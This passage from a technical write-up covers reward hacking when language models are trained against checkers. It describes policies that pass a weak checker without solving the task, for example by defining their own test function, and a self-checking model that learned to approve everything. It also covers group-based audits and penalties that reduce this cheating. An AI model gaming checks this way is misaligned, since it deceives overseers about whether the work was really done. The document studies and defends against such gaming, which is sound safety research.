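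A similar argument limits automatic repairs. Suppose the checker accepts both good and bad answers, and imagine a second world with the same log but with the good and bad answers swapped. An update that makes only the bad answers rarer in the first world makes only the good ones rarer in the second. Therefore, no correction based on the log alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee to remove only the bad answers.

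This result concerns what can be guaranteed across every possible assignment of good and bad. Citation counts can still be useful when combined with knowledge from outside the log. For example, a developer who knows that eight citations on a one-line claim are usually padding can rule out the assignments in which all eight are useful. A held-out checker that reads the passages provides more of this outside knowledge, as does a person who labels a sample of answers.

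A modest number of labels can make a large difference. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added a correction that used true labels for accepted answers to make the wrong ones less likely. The share of correct answers rose to 97.2% when every accepted answer was labeled and to 95.2% when a quarter were. The task is artificial and the labels had no errors, so citation training would probably gain less.

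### Where to spend a stronger checker

When a developer can run a better checker on only some of the answers, the choice of answers matters a lot. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied this choice on programming problems. The weaker check ran the tests, but a model could pass without solving the problem by defining its own test function. The stronger check ran the real tests. They started from a model that already cheated in about a quarter of its training answers.

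Their method follows from the way GRPO computes advantages. In a group of $K$ answers where $k$ pass and the rest fail, each passing answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of 16 answers, a passing answer's advantage (its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation) is 3.75 if one answer passes, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.56 if twelve pass. An answer that passes by cheating therefore gains most when few others pass. So the program sorts the groups by number of passes and sends whole groups to the stronger checker, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has checked about a third of the batch's passing answers.

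A caught cheat should get a lower reward than an ordinary failure. If a pass gets $a$ and a failure gets $b$, a caught cheat gets $2b - a$, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. Here a pass got 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a cheat got −2.5. If cheats were scored as ordinary failures, all the answers in a group where every pass was a cheat would have the same score, and the update would do nothing. With the lower reward, the advantages reverse and the policy learns to avoid cheating.

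| Answers sent to the stronger checker | Cheating in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passing answers at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36% to 52% |
| Whole groups with the fewest passes first | near zero |

The last three rows cover three runs each, with the same penalty and budget rule. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many checks as either random method, because the budget was a share of the passing answers and cheating soon became rare. On a second task, arithmetic puzzles, this method's accuracy stayed within about two points of a full audit's, with 28% of the checks.

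The stronger checker must check a minimum share of the passing answers to keep cheating low. When it checked only a tenth of them, cheating stayed above 40% in both runs. A much heavier penalty at the same share worked at first, but cheating rose from 2% to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% soon after training resumed.

For citations, the lookups and string comparisons could be the simpler check, and an entailment model or a person could be the stronger one. If an answer passes only when all its citations pass the three mechanical tests, the only one of the four Saltmere answers to pass is the one that exactly quotes irrelevant passages. It would therefore be the first to get the stronger check. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, it would get −1 once the stronger check caught it, and the update would push the model away from it.

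The method would be less suited to a policy that already passes the cheap tests nearly every time, because its bad answers would mostly be in groups that the audit reaches last. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they treated caught cheats as ordinary failures: cheating spread, and the share of it in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. They also assumed that the stronger checker has no errors the policy could learn to exploit, which is a strong assumption for an entailment model.

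### Changing the checker in the middle of a run

A checker that was accurate before training may become less accurate because the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robot policies, similarly argues that training against a checker changes the data it later receives, so its original calibration no longer holds. That is a reason to repeat the edits on fresh answers during training, and perhaps to update the checker.

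Updating the checker automatically is risky if the new version learns from a flawed signal. According to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a reward model that keeps learning from a flawed reward without filtering its data would learn the flaw. Freezing the model prevented hacking only where it had already captured the true reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the policy served as its own checker and training updated both at once. The model learned to approve everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

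Neither problem applies when an engineer finds and fixes a bug in a rule. There is little reason to leave a known exploit in place just to keep the reward constant. Li and colleagues' correction took effect within about ten steps, which suggests that a correction can work even after cheating has become common. A quick fix is risky because, as HERALD found, a new penalty can cancel an old one and reopen the gap that the old one had closed.

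A reasonable compromise is to keep the checker fixed within each stage of training and change it only between stages:

1. Stop when the held-out score and the reward separate, and read the answers that gained the most.
2. Write an edit that reproduces the fault in a saved answer, and confirm that the current reward fails the test.
3. Change the rule, then rerun every earlier edit as well as the new one.
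4. Clear the cache of old verdicts and rescore the saved answers, so that scores from before and after the change are comparable.
5. Resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread, if there is one, and watch for its return.

The held-out checker should stay the same throughout and stay out of the reward, even after it catches a problem. If it were added to the reward, the policy would start to learn to exploit its flaws too, and the developer would need another held-out checker.
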